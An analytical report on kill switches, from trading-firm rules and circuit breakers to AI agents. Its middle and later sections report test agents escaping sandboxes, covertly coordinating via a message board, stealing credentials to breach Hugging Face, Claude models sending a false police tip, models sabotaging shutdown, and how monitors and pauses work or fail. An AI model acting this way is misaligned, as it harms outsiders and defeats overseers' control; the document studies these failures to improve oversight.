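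Limits also need regular review. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. Staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. The increase was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the limit until after the error two years later.

### Kill switches for trading firms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which is also part of British law, is more specific than the American rule. A firm that trades by algorithm must block orders that are unusually large or outside set price limits. Before the firm can release a blocked order, its risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated employee turns it back on. This throttle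 would have suited Knight's fault well, because it does not depend on anyone knowing why the software is repeating itself.

Article 12 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one strategy's orders without cancelling the rest. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, a single decision must be enough to withdraw the orders at once, though this does not have to be done with a single button.

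The regulation also covers some of what Perez finds missing from the AI Act's "stop" button. Firms must have a policy on using the kill functionality, and their compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to it. Each firm still decides what evidence would justify using it.

Exchanges provide a second safeguard. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a trading venue must be able to cancel a member's orders if they are erroneous duplicates, or if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself.

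In the United States, the NYSE proposed optional limits that let a brokerage, or the clearing firm that bears the risk of its trades, choose the threshold and the automatic response (SEC, 2020). The exchange later proposed a cap on the rate of orders because members had asked for one, and several rivals already offered something similar (SEC, 2024). In March 2026, it gave brokers on its trading floor wider access to these limits and to its kill switch (PolicyRisk, *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade*, 2026).

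An exchange's limit can work even when the brokerage's own software is faulty, though each exchange can count only the orders it receives. One of the NYSE's limits adds purchases and sales together, according to the SEC. Under a limit that subtracted sales from purchases, Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions would have counted as only $350 million.

### Positions left after a stop

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet been filled, but it cannot reverse completed trades. When Knight stopped the router, it still held $6.65 billion of positions, and each 1% move against it would cost about $67 million. It eventually lost about 7% of the positions' value.

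Knight's own trading had probably made that loss worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Once Knight stopped, prices were likely to move back, leaving it with losses on shares it had bought too high or sold too low. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

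Blocking only half of a linked trade can create an unwanted position. In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares simultaneously for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into two orders and resubmitted 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

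The EU rules require firms to be able to shut down without disrupting the market, and to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions afterward. A refinery faces a similar problem when it stops one unit while another is still sending it liquid.

### Halting the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone from trading when prices fall too far. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in a day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

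These halts are meant for general panics. Knight's error mainly distorted individual stocks, and the 4% fall during Citigroup's error would have been too small to trigger a halt. In a simulation from *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), halting trading in a single stock and limiting its price worked about equally well against mistaken orders.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how the exchanges found their current thresholds for halting trading largely by trial and error. In October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when trading resumed, and the market closed early after a total fall of about 7%. Many in the industry thought the low thresholds had added to the selling, so the exchanges raised the first one to 10%. In May 2010, the Dow fell about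 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the first threshold to 7%.

Investors may sell faster when a circuit breaker is about to halt trading, because they worry about being stuck with falling shares. Their selling then makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a model of a market with and without a circuit breaker and found that the breaker made prices much more volatile as they approached the threshold. Trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 followed the same pattern. But prices tend to be volatile in any steep fall, so the conclusion that the breaker caused the volatility depends partly on the model.

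The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted trading four times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group included representatives of the exchanges and of FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, with advisers from large financial firms. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market, and it found no magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a halt. It argued that the 7% threshold had not been drawing prices towards it, because the index kept falling after trading resumed. This is weak evidence, because price movements after a halt don't show how fast prices were falling before it.

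WFE, the exchanges' trade association, has more direct evidence. It found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts and selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in defending their rules, but this finding seriously challenges the idea that fear of a halt always speeds up selling.

China's circuit breaker worked much worse. China introduced it in January 2016 with a 5% threshold, and abolished it after it tripped on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information. Chinese share prices were already volatile, so ordinary bad news could bring them close to the threshold.

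In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen recommends wider thresholds for volatile markets. Chen also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone, and he saw no obvious signs of it before the halts of March 2020. This approach might prevent some needless halts, but disorder is harder to define in advance than a 7% fall, and somebody would have to recognise it within minutes.

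## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Knight Capital's faulty router repeated one mistake until staff disconnected it, but an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way around it, so a fix can stop working within hours.

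The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each one worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

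### Six weeks of warnings

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on this server, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
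| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle July's security incident do not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags an agent scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the scan to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server has crashed, and staff find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes its hacking tests on 7 July |
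| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on the package server | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, two weeks after the scan and six days after OpenAI opened its security incident. They had finished with Hugging Face by 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

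Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour. The account is more believable where it describes several decisions that reflect badly on OpenAI, but OpenAI gives few reasons for those decisions. In August, the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings.

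### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. That is roughly three a minute for four days. Each failure left a trace for investigators to interpret, and Hugging Face said that such agents greatly increase the amount of evidence defenders have to work through.

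On 20 July, while investigating their own alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and so realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server.

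Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. For three days after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Target also learned of its breach from an outsider, the Justice Department, but the department knew which company to contact.

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder might use those credentials to interfere with later alarms, but OpenAI does not report that the agents did so.

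Staff needed some of those hours to work out what to stop. The alert concerned accounts on the package server, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Knight's staff had similar trouble tracing their unwanted trades. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by task, type of agent or type of workload.

Even when a company tries to shut down a model, it may miss a version of it. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version of the model, which had been handling little traffic.

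### Early signs that nobody escalated

The alarm on 27 June was correct. The people who answered it found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but they still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI has not explained why, but in a hacking test, a network scan may look like an agent doing its job. Workers at DuPont's La Porte plant likewise had a familiar explanation for their high-pressure alarms.

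A mistaken stop would have cost OpenAI little, because it could have run the test again. Suppose the stop would have wasted $100,000 in computing and staff time. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing needed to investigate the breach cost OpenAI $4–15 million. If we count only the lower figure as the harm averted, the intervention threshold is about 2.4%. Nobody in June could have known the eventual cost, but staff had already confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways OpenAI had not intended. It is hard to see how the chance of serious harm could have seemed lower than one in 40.

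One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff found it in June, but the leaders running the response in early July did not know it existed or understand what it meant. They treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. In Perez's terms, OpenAI had the technical means to stop the run but lacked a clear trigger and a rule about whose knowledge counted.

The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, while the first message board was in use. It later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, agents using that model created a new message board within about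 two days. In most of the earlier cases, waiting left less harm to prevent, but here it probably also gave the model more practice at evading its limits.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. In the blog post, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it uses "could". "Should" is more accurate, at least for the June alarm.

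### Containment that failed within a day

OpenAI intervened on 5 July by taking the server offline, revoking the agents' credentials, removing a shared login from new workloads and blocking the routes it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

They had found a different flaw in the same server. OpenAI had closed the known holes, but sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access could still reach a server that had it, which was what made the holes useful. Many sandboxes relied on this server, so one flaw in it could defeat the isolation of them all. After the second failure, OpenAI removed the server from this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It is now building two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

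Better isolation does not remove an agent's reasons for trying to escape. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look beyond the limits of the test. It also wants testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close supervision. Checking that tasks were solvable might have removed many of the 198 tasks OpenAI's agents worked on, although a test of maximum ability needs some problems that no model has solved yet.

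Clearer instructions could help too. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents given ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Some of that caution might also lower their scores, so it is reasonable to leave the controls out when measuring ability, but tests without them need stronger isolation.

### A monitor that was not running

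OpenAI already had software, called chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents earlier. It automatically reviews the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI used it on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini's magazine that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

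The hacking filters were switched off because a filter that blocks a model's attacks would ruin a test of how well it attacks. That reason does not apply to the monitor, which only reads a copy of the model's reasoning and so does not affect the result. The monitor does cost money to run, and somebody has to respond to its alerts.

OpenAI has since tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents regained internet access more than three days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. The agents were also often candid in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

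But this test was done in hindsight, after OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour that occurred. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the improved system would have raised that week. A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a correct alarm reached staff, and the run continued.

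Future agents may be less candid. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor advanced AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. The paper was written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all use of tools. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review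 the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of receiving evidence of concerning activity. It pages staff at any hour about a suspected breach of a critical security boundary. They then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

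The new rule reverses the default. In June the test continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, and the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. The rule also changes what the on-call staff have to decide. In June they established that the alert was real, then judged that the activity could go on. Under the new rule as written, they would have to stop a real breach of a critical boundary, even in a test where hacking was expected.

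Much depends on which alerts count as critical. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. This list would supply the missing trigger for escalation. OpenAI is also deciding who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The decision about restarts deserves as much care as the one about stopping, since the breach followed a restart.

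A pause causes fairly little disruption here because developers can usually continue later from a saved copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it was gaming its rewards, then resumed from an earlier copy. But frequent false alarms could still waste a lot of training time. Suppose one long training run produces 20 critical alerts a month, all false, and staff clear half of them before they cause a pause. If each of the other ten pauses the run for six hours, the run loses 60 hours, or about 8% of the month. Under that pressure, staff may start to clear alerts too easily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

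Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total computing, and the figure varies widely between workloads. If a company spent $100 million a year running the models it monitors, monitoring would add $20 million, which is more than experts think OpenAI spent on computing for its investigation. The delays to OpenAI's research, the harm to Hugging Face and the chance that the next breach will be worse make the expense easier to justify. OpenAI may not have counted Hugging Face's losses when it originally decided not to monitor. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

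Weak incentives are only part of the explanation, because the agents also attacked OpenAI itself. But the 30-minute rule is OpenAI's own policy, so the company can relax it without anyone's permission, which it could not do with a duty set by a law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### From a human pause to an automatic stop

The procedure's two half-hour limits allow up to an hour between suspicious activity and a pause. On 11 July, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials for one another 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from one of its servers. An alert at that moment would have come too late to stop the credentials from spreading. The procedure works only if it catches agents during earlier, slower steps, such as first gaining internet access.

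OpenAI therefore wants to remove people from the most urgent decisions, with the stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In August it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it paged did not respond within a short time. This is a sensible first step because staff can still make the decision when they are available, and the test ends if they are asleep.

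By the end of August, Anthropic had already gone further for some of its tests, using a classifier that looks for agents probing or escaping their environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Because this control is inline, a false positive ends a harmless test, but that is usually a small loss if someone can rerun the evaluation.

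Using the classifier in training requires more care, because a model that earns less reward whenever it is caught may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to reduce that incentive.

### The two-week training pause

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environment and test its defences. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but some smaller runs had resumed.

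The breach was not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI had also found that Astra, then unreleased, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause shows that a leading AI company could halt valuable training when its leaders chose to. In June, its staff had not stopped a single test that would have cost far less to interrupt.

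### Claude on live websites

At Anthropic, detection was often weaker than intervention. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the internet connected by mistake.

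The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, though Claude may share some blind spots with the related models it was reviewing. Before these discoveries, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test records after the fact, so no one was alerted to the January case for seven months.

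On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

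One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic has since notified every agency involved in these cases and briefed the White House.

The tip did little damage, but actions like it are hard to catch. Agents routinely fill in web forms, so a monitor that looks for break-ins may not flag one. Catching the tip would require recognising that the website was real, that the form went to the police and that the story was invented. If a police department believed a similar message, it could investigate an innocent person.

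*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the cutoff holds, an agent in a test cannot send a false tip, even if a monitor doesn't understand what the agent is doing. But the cutoff makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that will use the live web for customers behaves differently on pages that cannot respond.

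AISI chose to restore some access. In August it had reported that agents deliberately given internet access acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened its internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

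## Whether companies can stop the AI agents they run

OpenAI needed five and a half hours to begin stopping agents on its own servers. Most companies that use AI agents have fewer specialists. They also have less control, because they rent the model from one firm and often buy the program that runs it from another. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether these companies are better at watching their agents than at stopping them.

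### Surveys that put monitoring ahead

The clearest evidence of a gap between monitoring agents and being able to stop them comes from Kiteworks, a company that sells software for controlling access to sensitive data. In late 2025 it surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders. Kiteworks' *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* (2026) reports that 58% had continuous monitoring of their agents, but only 40% had a kill switch.

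Kiteworks uses "governance" to cover monitoring, human approval checkpoints (59%) and data minimisation (56%), which means giving an agent only the data it needs. Its "containment" category covers kill switches, network isolation (45%) and purpose binding (37%), which limits what an agent is authorised to do. Frank Balonis, the company's security chief, wrote in TechInformed that containment stood at 37% to 40%, 15 to 20 points below governance. His containment range leaves out network isolation.

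The gap also depends on how the controls are grouped. A human checkpoint can block an action, so it counts as intervention, and data minimisation limits an agent's reach, so it counts as containment. Continuous monitoring is then the only control on the list that purely detects. The other five average 47%, about 11 points below monitoring.

The 18-point difference between monitoring and kill switches is too large to be chance in a random sample of 225, though Kiteworks' sample may not have been random. The company has an interest in finding a gap that its products can fill, but its explanation is plausible. Dashboards satisfy auditors, and logging requires no change to a company's systems, much as a tap on a network cable is easier to install than an inline control.

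The figures may also be out of date, because another 34% of respondents planned to add a kill switch. Kiteworks assumes that at most 70% of such plans succeed, which would bring the share with one up to about 64%, higher than the 2025 figure for monitoring.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, ran a larger poll of more than 3,400 people. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In the full results, 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

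The poll measures how ready organisations are to stop an AI system, not how quickly they notice a problem, so it cannot show that detection is ahead of intervention. Only 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, which suggests that detection may be weak too. The respondents included auditors and privacy staff, some of whom may work alongside an engineer who knows how to halt the system. Their uncertainty still matters if they are the first to notice harm and do not know whom to call.

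### Evidence that stopping is no further behind

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examines products instead of companies, shows a different pattern. It uses public information to describe 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, including IBM watsonx and n8n, could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

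Records of what an agent had done were less common. Ten products showed users detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring (activity statistics), or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit, though these products may still let users watch the agent work. Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine products.

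These numbers describe what developers publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the stop functions, and a product may have one that its public documents do not mention. Some stops are also too crude to be useful. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and suspects one of them. If halting a harmless agent costs $500 and stopping the harmful one would avert $20,000 of damage, as in the first section's example, stopping them all would lose money even if the suspicion were correct, because halting the other 49 would cost $24,500.

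A survey by Salt Security found that slightly more firms could interrupt agents automatically (17.5%) than could track their actions fully (12.5%), according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The difference is small, and "automatically" and "fully" are both demanding standards. The fact that both figures are low is more informative than the gap between them, especially since 49.8% of respondents reported or suspected that agents had done something unauthorised.

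Companies may also overestimate how well they can see what agents they have running. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey commissioned by the vendor Token Security, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into their agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Monitoring was periodic for 59%, so an agent might finish its work between checks.

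When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% of respondents require human approval for the action, 11% block it automatically, and 24% require a log entry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Under these policies, about twice as many companies hold or block the action as log it. But none of these rules helps with an agent the company does not know it has.

*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took an average of 15 hours, according to a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, another security vendor. That figure combines the two, so it does not show which was slower.

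### How the questions shape the answers

| Source | What it counted | Watching | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks | 225 leaders | 58% monitor continuously | 40% have a kill switch |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | – | 12% have a documented, regularly tested process |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products | 16 show traces or a summary of reasoning | 20 document a pause or stop |
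| Salt Security, via Radar Digital | Companies | 12.5% track agents fully | 17.5% interrupt agents automatically |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Companies whose agents exceed their scope | 24% log the action | 49% require approval or block it |

A single company could give very different but true answers to these questions. Suppose its programmers use a coding agent that each of them can stop from the keyboard. Staufer and colleagues would count the product as having a stop. The company's security chief might tell Kiteworks that there is no kill switch, because the security team cannot stop the agents centrally. An auditor might tell ISACA that the time needed to halt them is unknown. The company would also fail Salt Security's test, because a person has to press the key.

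Survey questions about human approval vary just as much. Kiteworks found approval checkpoints at 59% of organisations, but only 36% of ISACA's respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. Just over half of the companies in the Cloud Security Alliance survey let agents do low-risk work alone but have people review riskier actions. A company like this could truthfully say that it has checkpoints, that people do not approve most actions and that its agents act without sign-off.

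The surveys therefore suggest that monitoring is modestly ahead of central kill switches, but not that detection is generally ahead of intervention. Zorz also reports that only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, which means many have incomplete records even of the agents they know about. Isolation is uncommon in both the Kiteworks survey and the index of products. A better study would time how long companies take to stop a test agent when asked without warning.

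### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Records of actual harm do not depend on what companies say about themselves. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop rules for classifying them. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers.

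For each incident, both models received the same summary and up to eight reports. They classified whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed in advance. The AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. A later apology, lawsuit or software fix did not count as a stop. In the remaining 241, the system was usually halted by an institution:

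| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped, somebody had the means to do so and did not use them. The other 632 could have been stopped, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Among incidents involving agentic systems, technology was missing more often than authority, in 30 cases compared with five.

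This reversal is weak evidence about the software agents that companies now use in their offices, because only six of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology were software agents. Fifteen were vehicles and eight were robots. Among agentic systems, unused stops were also more common than missing technology. Perez's figures imply that 82 of the 120 agentic incidents ended without a stop. Technology or authority was missing in 35 of those, which leaves 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it.

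Many of the legal gaps involve outsiders who could not force someone else to stop a system, which is a different problem from a company being unable to stop its own. Courts, for example, kept using the COMPAS program to predict reoffending after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Perez also had a rule that classed AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal-gap cases. Without those 331, legal gaps would still outnumber technical ones, but only by 175 to 126.

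In 91% of incidents, the two models agreed on whether AI was central. They agreed on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They often disagreed when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. One model might label that stop available, while the other labeled it missing because nobody could compel the operator to act. Even when the models agreed, they could be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

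Reporting bias probably makes the 80% figure too high. If an employee halts an agent before it does damage, the incident is unlikely to reach the news or the database. The categories also do not separate harm nobody noticed from harm people noticed and allowed to continue. The study is good evidence that built-in stops rarely end publicly reported incidents, but it cannot show how often companies stop their agents.

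### What stopping an agent involves

An AI model cannot pay a bill by itself. It produces a request, and a separate program carries it out using credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give the program access to other systems. If an agent that pays suppliers' invoices begins to pay forged ones, the separate program is what makes those payments.

Staff could start by ending the program, which prevents it from sending new payment orders, but the bank will still process the orders it has already received. Other software may also restart the program automatically, as companies often arrange for programs meant to run all day. Stopping the model instead would prevent new requests, but the program could still carry out earlier ones. Perez identifies six places to halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and none of them undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere.

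Revoking the agent's credentials is a useful second measure because it works even if staff have missed a running copy of the program, but they need to know every credential the agent holds. An agent that loses access to the payment system might, for example, email an employee to request the payment. Some digital keys also keep working until they expire. Only 21% of companies in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so many may not have a complete list of what to revoke.

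The agent may have started other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of the job, such as one for each supplier. Sub-agents that run on other servers with their own credentials can continue after the original agent stops. Staff need a record of which agent started which, for the same reason that European trading firms must know which algorithm sent each order.

Stopping an agent can leave work half-finished. If the agent paid an invoice but had not yet recorded the payment, somebody may pay it again. Staff have to decide whether to complete each task or reverse it. Databases can make this easier by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they can't undo actions outside the database, such as sending an email. Cutting the power is quick but may destroy the logs that staff need to work out what happened.

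Companies can make this easier by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. Perez suggests holding transfers before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable and queuing messages before sending them. These measures work like the reversible pause in the first section's example. They are best reserved for actions that could do serious damage, and are unsuitable where waiting is dangerous.

Asking the agent to stop is not a reliable substitute for these measures. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and Perez found only two incidents in the database in which a system resisted being stopped. An agent can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his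 display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave him administrative control. A stop mechanism therefore needs to work without the agent's cooperation and check who is giving the order.

### Claude Code and HubSpot Breeze

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several of these controls. Based on Anthropic's documentation, Staufer and colleagues report that a user can pause or stop it at any time. By default it asks permission before it edits files or runs commands, and it can write only to the folder where the user started it and any subfolders. Users can switch on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking. They can also switch on a sandbox that isolates its commands from the network and the rest of the computer's files.

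The stop control works well for a programmer who is watching the screen. It cannot reverse a command that has already changed a database on another server, and it does not help a programmer who has left the agent running unattended. The sandbox could prevent some of that damage, but only if the programmer has turned it on and has not given the agent access to the database.

HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents that work with their customer records, depends more on permissions. Human approval is the default when a business sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it. Breeze agents work mainly with the business's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do to outsiders but doesn't protect the customer records, because the agents need access to those to do their job. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way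 to stop a running agent.

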